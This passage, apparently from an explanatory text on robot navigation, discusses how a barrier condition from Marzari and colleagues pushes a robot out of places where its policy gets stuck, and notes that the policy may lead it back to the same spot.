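Marzari and colleagues report that their barrier helped robots out of such situations, including some where the policy had stopped in open space. The barrier condition may explain this. If a place where the policy gets stuck counts as unsafe, h is negative there and the condition requires h to rise, so the robot has to move. Once the robot has left the unsafe region, the policy still has to find the way to the target. If it drives the robot back to the same place, the robot may repeat this without ever arriving.
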